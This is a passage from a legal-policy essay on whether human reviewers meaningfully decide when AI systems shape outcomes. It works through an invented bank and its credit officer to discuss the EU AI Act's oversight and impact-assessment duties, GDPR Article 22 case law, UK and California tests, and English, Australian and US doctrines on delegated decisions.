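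AI agents complicate the argument, because reviewing each of their steps would defeat most of the purpose of using them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the person in charge set rules before the agent starts, including when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. They consider this arguably in line with Article 14. The bank could forbid its document-collecting agent to close any application until an officer had looked at the file. That rule would have protected the applicant whose file the officer closed along with a batch of reminders. The bank would still need someone who could override or stop the agent, because no set of rules covers everything. Baum, Kiener and colleagues present their rules as an addition to live intervention.

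### An approver who always agrees

Suppose the officer has agreed with the system 200 times in a row. If the system is wrong in one file in 100, and the errors are independent, there is about a 13 per cent chance that those 200 files contained no errors (0.99 to the power of 200), so she may have had nothing to correct. After 1,000 agreements, that chance is only about one in 23,000. By then she has almost certainly approved some errors, and the expected number is about ten.

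Even that would not settle whether anyone broke the rules. Articles 14 and 26 require the provider and the bank to enable her to oversee the system. If she had the time, training, statements and authority, and still signed everything, the fault might be largely hers. The bank would find it harder to blame her if it had seen the 1,000 agreements and done nothing. If she had six minutes per file, a regulator could use the length of her queue to show that she had inadequate support, without counting her overrides.

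Her agreement with the system doesn't prove a lack of oversight either. According to Baum and Laux, a person who watches carefully and chooses not to intervene can be doing much of an overseer's job, if she would have stopped a faulty output. Seeding errors in the outputs she reviews can show whether she would have, which a record of her agreements can't. The EDPS is similarly cautious about the Spanish police officers who nearly always kept VioGén's score. It notes that their agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises questions about whether they judged for themselves.

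### What the applicant can find out

Article 26(11) requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The bank can't avoid this duty by pointing to the officer's signature, because the rule also covers systems that only assist. But the bank has to disclose only that it uses such a system, and one sentence in the application form might be enough.

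Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

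Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law provides a similar right for some automated decisions, so Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. It may be most useful for decisions like the self-employed man's, where a person signed, so it is uncertain whether data protection law treats the decision as automated.

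The bank could object that it refused the loan because of the officer's judgement, not the system's output. This defence is weak if she read only the memo. It would be stronger if she had recorded her own view before seeing the memo, but a bank with that record would have little reason to refuse an explanation.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus postponed only the high-risk rules in another chapter. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk start in December 2027. If an applicant asked for an explanation today, the bank would probably reply that it does not yet have a high-risk system.

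In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants these explanations to let people effectively challenge AI decisions. The bank might write to tell the self-employed man that an AI system assisted a credit officer, who made the final decision because of his irregular income. Even if all of that were true, he would not know that the memo left out his contract, or that the officer never opened his statements. A useful letter would tell him that the system summarised his bank statements, recommended declining and gave irregular income as the reason, and that the officer relied on its summary. He could then send the contract and ask someone to read it. To write such a letter, the bank would have to know what the officer looked at before she signed, which Article 26 does not clearly require it to record.

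## What does a fundamental rights impact assessment record about who decides?

Before the bank first uses its credit systems, it must write down how its officers will oversee them. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires this of certain deployers as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It will apply from December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. Article 27 comes closer than the rest of the Act to requiring an organisation to describe how it reaches its decisions.

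### Who has to carry one out

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services need a FRIA for every high-risk use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other private deployers need one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank therefore needs one for its loans. If it also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk too, but the bank, like most private employers, could use it without a FRIA, while a town council using the same software would need one.

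The duty also depends on how the provider classifies the system. A benefits office that used only an exempt summary tool, such as the one for medical reports in the European Commission's draft guidelines, would not have to write a FRIA, even if its case handlers decided mostly from the summaries. The bank may also avoid a FRIA for its scoring model by leaving the model unchanged, since older systems can stay exempt.

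### What it contains

Article 27 lists six elements.

| Element | What it could cover at the bank |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The steps from application to signature |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day, for every consumer loan |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including self-employed people |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Refusals based on a misleading account of uneven income |
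| (e) How the deployer implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Who reviews the memos, and how |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who looks into a disputed refusal |

Elements (a) and (e) bear most directly on who decides. Under (a), the bank has to describe its process as well as its software, so it should explain what the officer reads before she signs. Element (b) can help a regulator work out how much time each file gets. If the bank ran 800 applications a day through the memo writer and had ten officers, each file would get six minutes. Element (f) may show whether a complaint goes back to the officer who signed or to the team that wrote the language model's instructions.

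None of the six elements requires the bank to record which input determines the outcome. Article 27 doesn't require override rates, time per case or any test of whether an officer would notice a bad memo. Element (e) also ties the description to the provider's instructions. If those instructions call only for a trained person to review each memo, the bank can report that one does.

### The template and the data protection assessment

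The European Parliament and Council left the six elements unchanged in the Digital Omnibus, amending only the paragraphs on data protection and on the questionnaire template that the Commission's AI Office must develop. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft template (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), but no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

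Many deployers will already have written a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law requires before an organisation handles personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. In practice a DPIA concentrates on the data, while a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers the full range of rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination and social assistance, and must describe human oversight. Where a DPIA already meets a FRIA duty, the amended Article 27 lets the deployer refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA.

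EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, plans to monitor whether this becomes a shortcut that narrows FRIAs to data protection. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is less concerned. Its *AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that ECNL had itself recommended cross-references and that deployers must still assess the effect on fundamental rights. However, a cross-reference could hide a problem with oversight. The bank's DPIA might record which staff can open an applicant's file. A regulator who followed the reference would learn that the officer had access to the bank statements, but not whether she had time to read them.

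### How the document and the practice diverge

The bank writes its FRIA before anyone has used the system, so the FRIA can describe only planned oversight. Implicit delegation develops later, as queues grow and officers get used to signing without opening the file. Suppose each officer starts with 16 files a day, which allows half an hour for each, and has 80 a day two years later. Nobody decided to give up the officers' judgement, and a statement in the FRIA that a trained officer reviews each memo would still be true.

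Article 27 requires a deployer to update its FRIA if it "considers" that one of the elements has changed or is out of date. A regulator could argue that no reasonable bank would overlook a queue five times as long. That argument is strong if the bank committed in its FRIA to half an hour per file, but weak if it committed only to a review. The rule therefore gives deployers a reason to describe oversight vaguely, because a general description may never go out of date as a precise one does.

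In similar cases, the bank may also rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work if two branches lend in the same way. But a provider can't know how many files each officer will have. A branch with half the staff is not a similar case for the purposes of oversight, even if it uses the same software.

### What the authorities receive

After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and send it the completed template. Article 27 does not require the bank to wait for approval. It also doesn't expressly require a second notification after an update, so the authority may be relying on a description of how the bank worked in its first week using the system.

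The authority learns from the template what oversight the bank promised, and an inspector can compare that promise with staffing records and timestamps. The template alone can't show whether officers keep the promise. Comparing templates from different lenders could help a little. If 30 lenders described their oversight in the same words, the words probably came from a vendor, and the authority would have reason to visit a few of the lenders.

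Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents kept under the Act when they need them for their work. Under the Omnibus, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. These bodies can sometimes ask for technical testing of a system, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such a test might reveal that the bank's language model describes self-employed people unfavourably, but it would not show what officers do with those descriptions unless officers took part.

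The public can see only a summary of a FRIA's findings, which goes into the Act's public database except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The duty to submit this summary applies to public authorities, so the self-employed man could not look up a summary of the bank's assessment.

### What organisations do now

FRA based its report on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in five EU countries, but not lending. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks.

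Many assessments relied on human oversight to limit harm. In most cases it was unclear why a particular safeguard had been chosen, or whether anyone had tested it. One safeguard mentioned was telling staff clearly that they had final responsibility. That may make staff more careful, but it gives them no more time or information, so it could widen an accountability gap.

One interviewee, whose organisation had built and used a tool for classifying health conditions in social insurance claims, came close to describing implicit delegation. The interviewee regarded the tool as decision support because a person makes the decision, but added that if the person "just presses the button", it becomes "in a sense, an AI decision". The interviewee wondered whether this was really a matter of educating staff, and was unsure whether it made the system high-risk.

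A deployer may know little about the effect of its own system. One tool, for example, searches asylum hearings for information that might interest the security authorities. Its provider argued that it had no effect on asylum decisions. An organisation using the tool sends reports to those authorities and hears nothing back, which its interviewee called "a one-way ticket". That organisation could describe its own process accurately in a FRIA without knowing what anyone did with the results.

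These interviews took place before the duty applied or a template existed, and several interviewees asked for one. They are evidence that organisations were unprepared, but it is too early to conclude that FRIAs will fail. A template may not be enough, however. FRA cites a trial of an earlier Dutch assessment in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to complete it. The agency concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and knowledge to check it.

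ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is meant mainly for public authorities. Its central recommendation is that a FRIA should inform the decision to deploy a system instead of justifying it afterwards. Its five phases include a deployment decision with public reporting, followed by monitoring and review.

This order matters for oversight because a bank that learned before launch that its officers could not check the memos could hire more officers or drop the memo writer. If it had already bought the software and set the staffing budget, it would probably describe whatever oversight it could afford. Monitoring and review could also help the bank notice that the queue had grown. In its comments on the Omnibus, ECNL adds that the weaker duty on AI literacy could leave staff without the skill or confidence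 to challenge a system and lower the quality of FRIAs.

### Two versions of the bank's entry

Under element (e), the bank might write:

> A qualified credit officer reviews every AI-generated memo before signing a decision. Officers have full access to the applicant's file and may depart from the recommendation. They receive training on AI, including automation bias. A person always makes the final decision.

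The first three sentences could all be true of the day the officer declined the self-employed man, and the fourth is correct under the bank's own rules. A regulator could not tell this bank from one whose officers read every bank statement. A second version would reveal the difference:

> Each officer handles about 80 files a day, or six minutes per file. Reading three years of bank statements takes about 20 minutes, so officers decide most applications from the memo alone. They see its recommendation first and must write a justification only if they depart from it. Before launch, we gave officers 200 closed borderline files, each with one of two accurate memos chosen at random. The choice of memo determined at least 45 per cent of their decisions. The head of lending is accountable for the instructions used to produce the memos. We will repeat this test every six months and update this entry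 if the results change clearly or the daily queue changes by more than ten files.

The bank could write all of this before first use, because the test needs only closed files and the bank can work out the queue from the staffing plan. It can't predict how officers' habits will change, so it promises to repeat the test. The fixed limit on the queue also makes it harder for the bank to decide that nothing important has changed. Even this version would not cover the chatbot on the officer's phone.

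The bank has reason to prefer the first version, because the second could become evidence that its officers lack the support Article 26 requires. It can avoid having such a result to disclose by never running the test. Running it would probably lead the bank to change the process before launch, which is the effect ECNL wants a FRIA to have.

It is unclear whether Article 27 already requires something like the second version. A regulator could point out that element (e) concerns how the bank implements oversight, and a list of officers' powers does not explain that. The risk that officers will sign misleading memos also seems to belong among the specific risks of harm under (d). The bank could reply that (e) refers to the provider's instructions, and that the template is meant to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". The regulator has the better argument about the assessment's purpose,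 but the bank has a reasonable defence based on the wording.

The final template could settle much of this with questions about how many files each reviewer handles, how long a proper check takes and what any tests have found. National authorities may also be able to demand more from public bodies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, so a country could require deeper assessments from them without giving AI providers grounds to challenge the requirement under EU law. On that view, a government could make its benefits offices test their case handlers before launch, but the argument does not extend to a private bank.

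## When does the law treat a signed decision as not really the signer's?

The bank describes its oversight in an assessment written before the system is in use. If the self-employed man disputes his refusal, the issue will be how the bank reached that one decision, and his lawyer may argue that the officer's signature should not count. Data protection law supports this argument when a person's part in a decision was too slight to be meaningful. Public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, supports it when an official let someone else decide for her or did not find out enough to decide.

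### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU treated this right as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

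The bank might think that Article 22 does not apply to it, since an officer signs every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument after a lender received negative information from it and rejected a woman's loan application. When she asked SCHUFA to show her its data and erase some that she believed was wrong, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual loan decisions.

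The Court of Justice found the word "decision" broad enough to cover calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because the lender had formally made the decision, and the lender would be unable to explain it because SCHUFA had done the calculation. The ruling closes this accountability gap by treating SCHUFA, which has the information, as a decision-maker.

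The judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. They took the German court's finding as given, although such a finding, like a low override rate, shows that decisions matched the score but not necessarily that the score influenced them. Because the ruling refers to the score's "determining role", a bank that refused almost all low scorers could defend itself by showing that its officers would have decided the same way without the score. The bank could test this by giving officers closed files with altered scores.

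SCHUFA was an outside agency, and the Court's concern about a gap arose because three parties were involved. The invented bank runs its own scoring model and can explain its scores, so it could argue that the officer makes the only decision. But the Court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on who owns the model, and a low score harms an applicant just as much if the bank calculated it. The memo raises the same issue because it also profiles the man, even though it isn't a probability, and the officer may rely on it even more than on the score.

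### What a reviewer has to do

When four drivers sued Uber, the Dutch courts had to consider how much a human reviewer must contribute to a decision. Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and two members of a specialised team then had to agree before the company closed a driver's account. The Amsterdam district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. It considered the reviews not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023).

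In its internal protocols, Uber told reviewers to analyse facts beyond the software's output. But it did not explain to the appeal court how the reviewers had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its staff had. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which it said included meaningful human review.

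The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible enough. An interview is better evidence than a second signature because the interviewer hears information that the software did not supply. It isn't conclusive, since the outcome may already be fixed when the interview takes place. The court also gave weight to what Uber had failed to show, which helps people like the drivers, who can't see a company's records of its reviews.

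European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review must be more than a token gesture. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on the Amsterdam rulings, summarises these guidelines. BDK Advokati adds that the reviewer should consider all relevant data. The bank's officer has the authority and probably the competence, but she did not open the bank statements. If the bank could produce only its rules and her signature, its case would look much like Uber's. A ten-minute call to the applicant would have strengthened the bank's case, and he would probably have mentioned his new contract.

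In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers' accounts, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger and that Uber will appeal. Uber denies automating permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The fine shows how large the penalty for breaching Article 22 can be, but the decision offers little guidance on a reviewer who signs too quickly, because the authority found no human intervention at all.

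### Explaining an automated decision

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of this phrase in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

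The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

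Telling people what would have changed the result comes close to telling them who decided. The self-employed man would benefit from knowing that the memo would have recommended a loan if it had included his new contract. To tell him that, the bank would have to run his file again with the contract included. To tell him whether the result would have changed, it would also need to know whether the officer would have followed the new memo, which is harder to establish after she has refused him.

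A person may have no right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR if the decision was not solely automated. The Amsterdam appeal court limited that right to decisions covered by Article 22. Metikoš considers this reading understandable but too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority read the right more widely in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The draft AI Act contained no right to an explanation when Metikoš wrote, but the final Act includes one in Article 86.

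### The attempt to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a companion to the AI part of the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. It would instead have listed the cases in which organisations may automate a decision, and companies could have relied on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would help a bank that employs credit officers, because it can hardly argue today that automation is the only way to decide on a loan.

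Member states removed the change to Article 22 from a first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The package's two parts then moved at different speeds. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI part by May 2026, while the data part had diverged sharply from it, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June. The AI part became law in July, but no amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law by early December, so the ban and the SCHUFA ruling remain in place.

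### Two definitions of human involvement

Article 22 does not define "solely". The UK and California rules both include tests, which differ in how much they require of a reviewer.

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The UK has also dropped its general ban on solely automated significant decisions. Organisations can now make most of these decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, although Article 22B keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such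 as health records.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

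| | UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must do | Be involved in a "meaningful" way, which the law leaves mostly undefined | Meet three conditions on knowledge, analysis and authority |
| Whether she must look beyond the output | Not stated, but the part played by profiling is relevant | Yes, at other relevant information |
| What people get if she fails the test | Information, a chance to put their case, human intervention and a right to contest | Advance notice, information about the decision and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
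| An officer who reads only the memo | Could be argued either way | Probably not involved |

California's wording is harder to satisfy by rubber-stamping than the UK's. An applicant's bank statements are relevant to whether he can repay, so an officer who never opens them has not analysed the relevant information. A business could still argue about what "analyse" requires, since the rules set no minimum time. The UK test leaves more to regulators and courts, who can adapt it to new ways of working. It also lets ministers lower the standard for a whole class of decisions.

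An earlier California draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. That would have included most credit memos, but the regulator removed it in 2025 after objections that the rules were too broad. The final test would still do little for the bank's American applicants. California counts lending as a significant decision, but its privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. The test matters more to employers, landlords and others outside the exemption.

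### All or nothing

These laws treat an officer's involvement in a decision as either meaningful or not, though it is a matter of degree. Once her involvement counts as meaningful, none of the special safeguards for automated decisions apply. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that in the UK, Article 22C does not cover such decisions even where AI materially influences the outcome.

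Suppose two British lenders refuse two similar applicants because of the same misleading memo. The first lender has no reviewer, so its customer has the right to receive information, put his case and ask for a person to reconsider. The second lender has an officer who reads the memo, glances at one bank statement and signs. If a court considers that just enough human involvement, the second customer has none of those rights and may be worse off than if the lender had openly automated the decision, even though the memo may have influenced both refusals almost equally.

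A lender therefore has a reason to provide just enough review to pass the test. The threshold can also help applicants, because a company that wants to avoid the safeguards has to give its reviewers real authority and be ready to prove it. How much it helps depends on where courts set it. California's wording suggests a threshold that would require most of what an applicant could want from a reviewer. But if a signature and a written policy were enough, lenders could avoid the safeguards with almost no effort.

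Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision chain. A test that required only this would accept every rubber-stamped decision. Baum and Laux also point out that, of two people in the same position, one may form a judgement independently of the system and the other through it. The UK and California tests both leave room for a court to consider this difference, but neither requires independence. An officer could carefully analyse everything in front of her and still see the applicant as the memo described him.

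The tests also apply to single decisions, where the evidence is weakest because a randomised trial of memos gives only an overall rate. The SCHUFA ruling partly avoids this problem because it depends on what usually follows from a low score. The Amsterdam court dealt with it by expecting Uber to explain what its reviewers had contributed in each driver's case.

### The duty to inquire

Public law has no such threshold, so an English court can review an official's decision however much or little software contributed to it. Public law does not normally govern a private bank's lending, so a better example here is a benefits office whose officials work from AI-written memos.

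*Tameside*, reported in 1977, is the leading case on how much an official must find out. A newly elected council in the north of England wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils before the school year began, and he ordered it to follow the plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

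Huq argues that this duty covers AI-assisted decisions. When AI materially influences a decision, officials should examine the case and also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much they must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. A benefits office that relied largely on AI summaries to refuse claims might have to know how often the summaries leave out medical evidence. It would need to know much less about a tool that only sorted its post.

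On this view, a decision can be unlawful even if the official was closely involved in it. She might spend half an hour on a claim, which would probably satisfy any data protection test, but rely on a summary that nobody in her office had ever compared with the original records. The duty also falls on the authority, which chose the tool and can test it, whereas an official with 80 claims a day cannot investigate a language model by herself.

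The duty has limits. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far to go. Even if further checks would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an official's discretion is, the more important it is that they have the relevant information. This should help people challenging decisions that rest mostly on judgement.

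Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough. Huq reports that Craig argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can meet this concern. If an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it would be irrational under the ordinary test.

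Craig and Huq would probably disagree about an authority that made only limited inquiries. Suppose the benefits office accepted the vendor's statement that its summaries are 95 per cent accurate and never tested them on its own claimants. Under the ordinary standard, a judge might find that a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with that. Under Craig's stricter review, the judge could ask whether the figure held for people with complicated illnesses. Huq's approach needs no change in the law, but it works only if judges are willing to treat such details as central. They might be willing where liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case, *AH and IS*, which suggests that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some detention decisions than lawyers had thought.

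### Deciding at another's dictation

A court can also set aside a decision because the official let someone else make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister and, although he had signed it, his policy had left it to the agriculture minister.

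In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) applies this line of cases to automated systems. Officials may take advice, as long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. In the 1992 case *Walsh*, a Home Secretary erred by rubber-stamping other people's advice. Sales worries that officials will rely "unthinkingly" on an algorithm's result. He suggests that using an algorithm could be lawful where an official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions are close to the test that data protection authorities apply under Article 22, though they come from much older law.

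*Lavender* was a comparatively easy case because the minister had a policy that anyone could read. When delegation is implicit, there is no such policy. A claimant could use in court an instruction telling benefits office staff never to depart from a memo. But if staff merely stopped departing from memos as their queues grew, he would have to prove a habit, and managers could truthfully reply that every official was free to disagree.

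Sales also raises a problem that affects even open delegation. When a statute gives a power to a minister, English law generally lets civil servants in the minister's department exercise it, under the *Carltona* doctrine. He cautions against assuming that this extends to an automated system. A power to delegate to a person also does not necessarily include a power to delegate to software. If an authority recognised that its memos were settling claims and tried to formalise the arrangement, it might find that it had no legal power to do so. It would then have a reason to keep describing the system as an aid. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans a project on automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

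### Can a letter be a decision if nobody made one?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered an official letter that had no human decision behind it. Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter, in a deputy commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stating that this figure included the interest. An officer had entered information into a template, and a computer had generated the letter. Mr Pintarich paid the lump sum, but the tax office then said that he still owed interest and that nobody had decided to waive it.

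Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. No official had gone through the process of deciding to cancel the interest, so the letter did not contain a decision that Pintarich could enforce. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automated decision-making, and he was concerned about the uncertainty for people who act on official letters.

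Under the majority's approach, a signature without thought would not be enough, which could help people challenge rubber-stamping. If the benefits office refused a claim on the basis of an unread memo, the claimant could argue that nobody had yet decided it and ask a court to order a proper decision. But *Pintarich* also shows how an authority can use the rule against the person affected. Unlike Pintarich, the tax office knew how it had produced the letter. If an authority can disown a favourable letter by pointing out that no official thought about it, people cannot safely rely on any letter that a computer might have written.

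Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. This gives people a definite decision to rely on or challenge, but it makes the official the formal author of decisions she may never have seen. Sales expects that UK courts will have to decide whether an automated system's output is legally a "decision". He thinks this may matter little where AI helps an active human decision-maker. A person who signs without reading is harder to classify, because she takes part in every case without actively deciding any.

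### The duty to consider evidence that courts rarely check

Long before computers, American courts considered whether an official could sign a decision without considering the evidence himself. The question arose in litigation over the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The secretary of agriculture had set maximum fees after a long hearing. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this would be unlawful if true because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear".

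He accepted that the secretary could miss the hearing and that subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it. An official who read an accurate AI summary and checked the important passages might meet this standard, but one who adopted an AI recommendation without considering any evidence would not.

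The case went back to a lower court, and the secretary, Henry Wallace, testified about how he had worked. According to the Supreme Court's 1938 summary of his evidence, he had dipped into the bulky record for the gist, read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. He maintained that the conclusion was his own, but described it as his "independent reactions" to his staff's findings. A credit officer who reads the memo and agrees with it could honestly say the same. The Court set the order aside for a different reason, namely that the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case.

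Wallace issued a new order, and the agents' lawyers questioned him again about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that he should never have been questioned about this. Justice Frankfurter compared Wallace to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a decision, and held that the administrative process deserved the same respect.

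There are good reasons for this rule. Senior officials make thousands of decisions and could spend much of their time giving evidence about them, and staff might advise less frankly if they expected lawyers to ask about every conversation. No secretary could read every record in full. But the rule makes the 1936 duty to consider the evidence very hard to enforce, because a person who suspects that an official did not consider it normally can't ask her. American courts also presume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

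Together, these rules protect implicit delegation from discovery. Suppose an American benefits official signs a refusal four seconds after opening an AI-written memo. The official record contains the evidence, the memo's findings and her signature, just as it would if she had spent an hour on the claim. The two cases differ in what she opened, in what order and for how long, and lawyers asked Wallace similar questions. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), courts have allowed such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where the agency made no formal findings that could explain its decision. A language model can supply formal findings for every file, so the claimant would need evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before he could ask the questions that might reveal it.

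Software logs might help a claimant show that an official signed a decision without considering it. A court could admit a record that a file was open for four seconds without having the official cross-examined, because the record is not testimony about anyone's thoughts. The agency might object that the log was not part of the evidence it used to decide, and that drafts and internal advice are confidential. If the court accepted both objections, the claimant would have only the signature and the presumption that it was in order.

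English judicial review presents a similar obstacle, although it has no equally famous rule about officials' thinking. As Sales explains, courts seldom hear oral evidence or order an authority to disclose documents. They have generally refused to let claimants look behind an authority's account unless something suggests it may be inaccurate, and rely instead on the authority's duty to explain all the relevant facts candidly. That works if the authority knows how its officials use the memos. A benefits office that has never looked at its own timestamps could tell the court in good faith, but wrongly, that an official considered every claim. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Uber's failure to explain what its reviewers had done counted against it.

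## What does bank model risk guidance ask about decisions that models shape?

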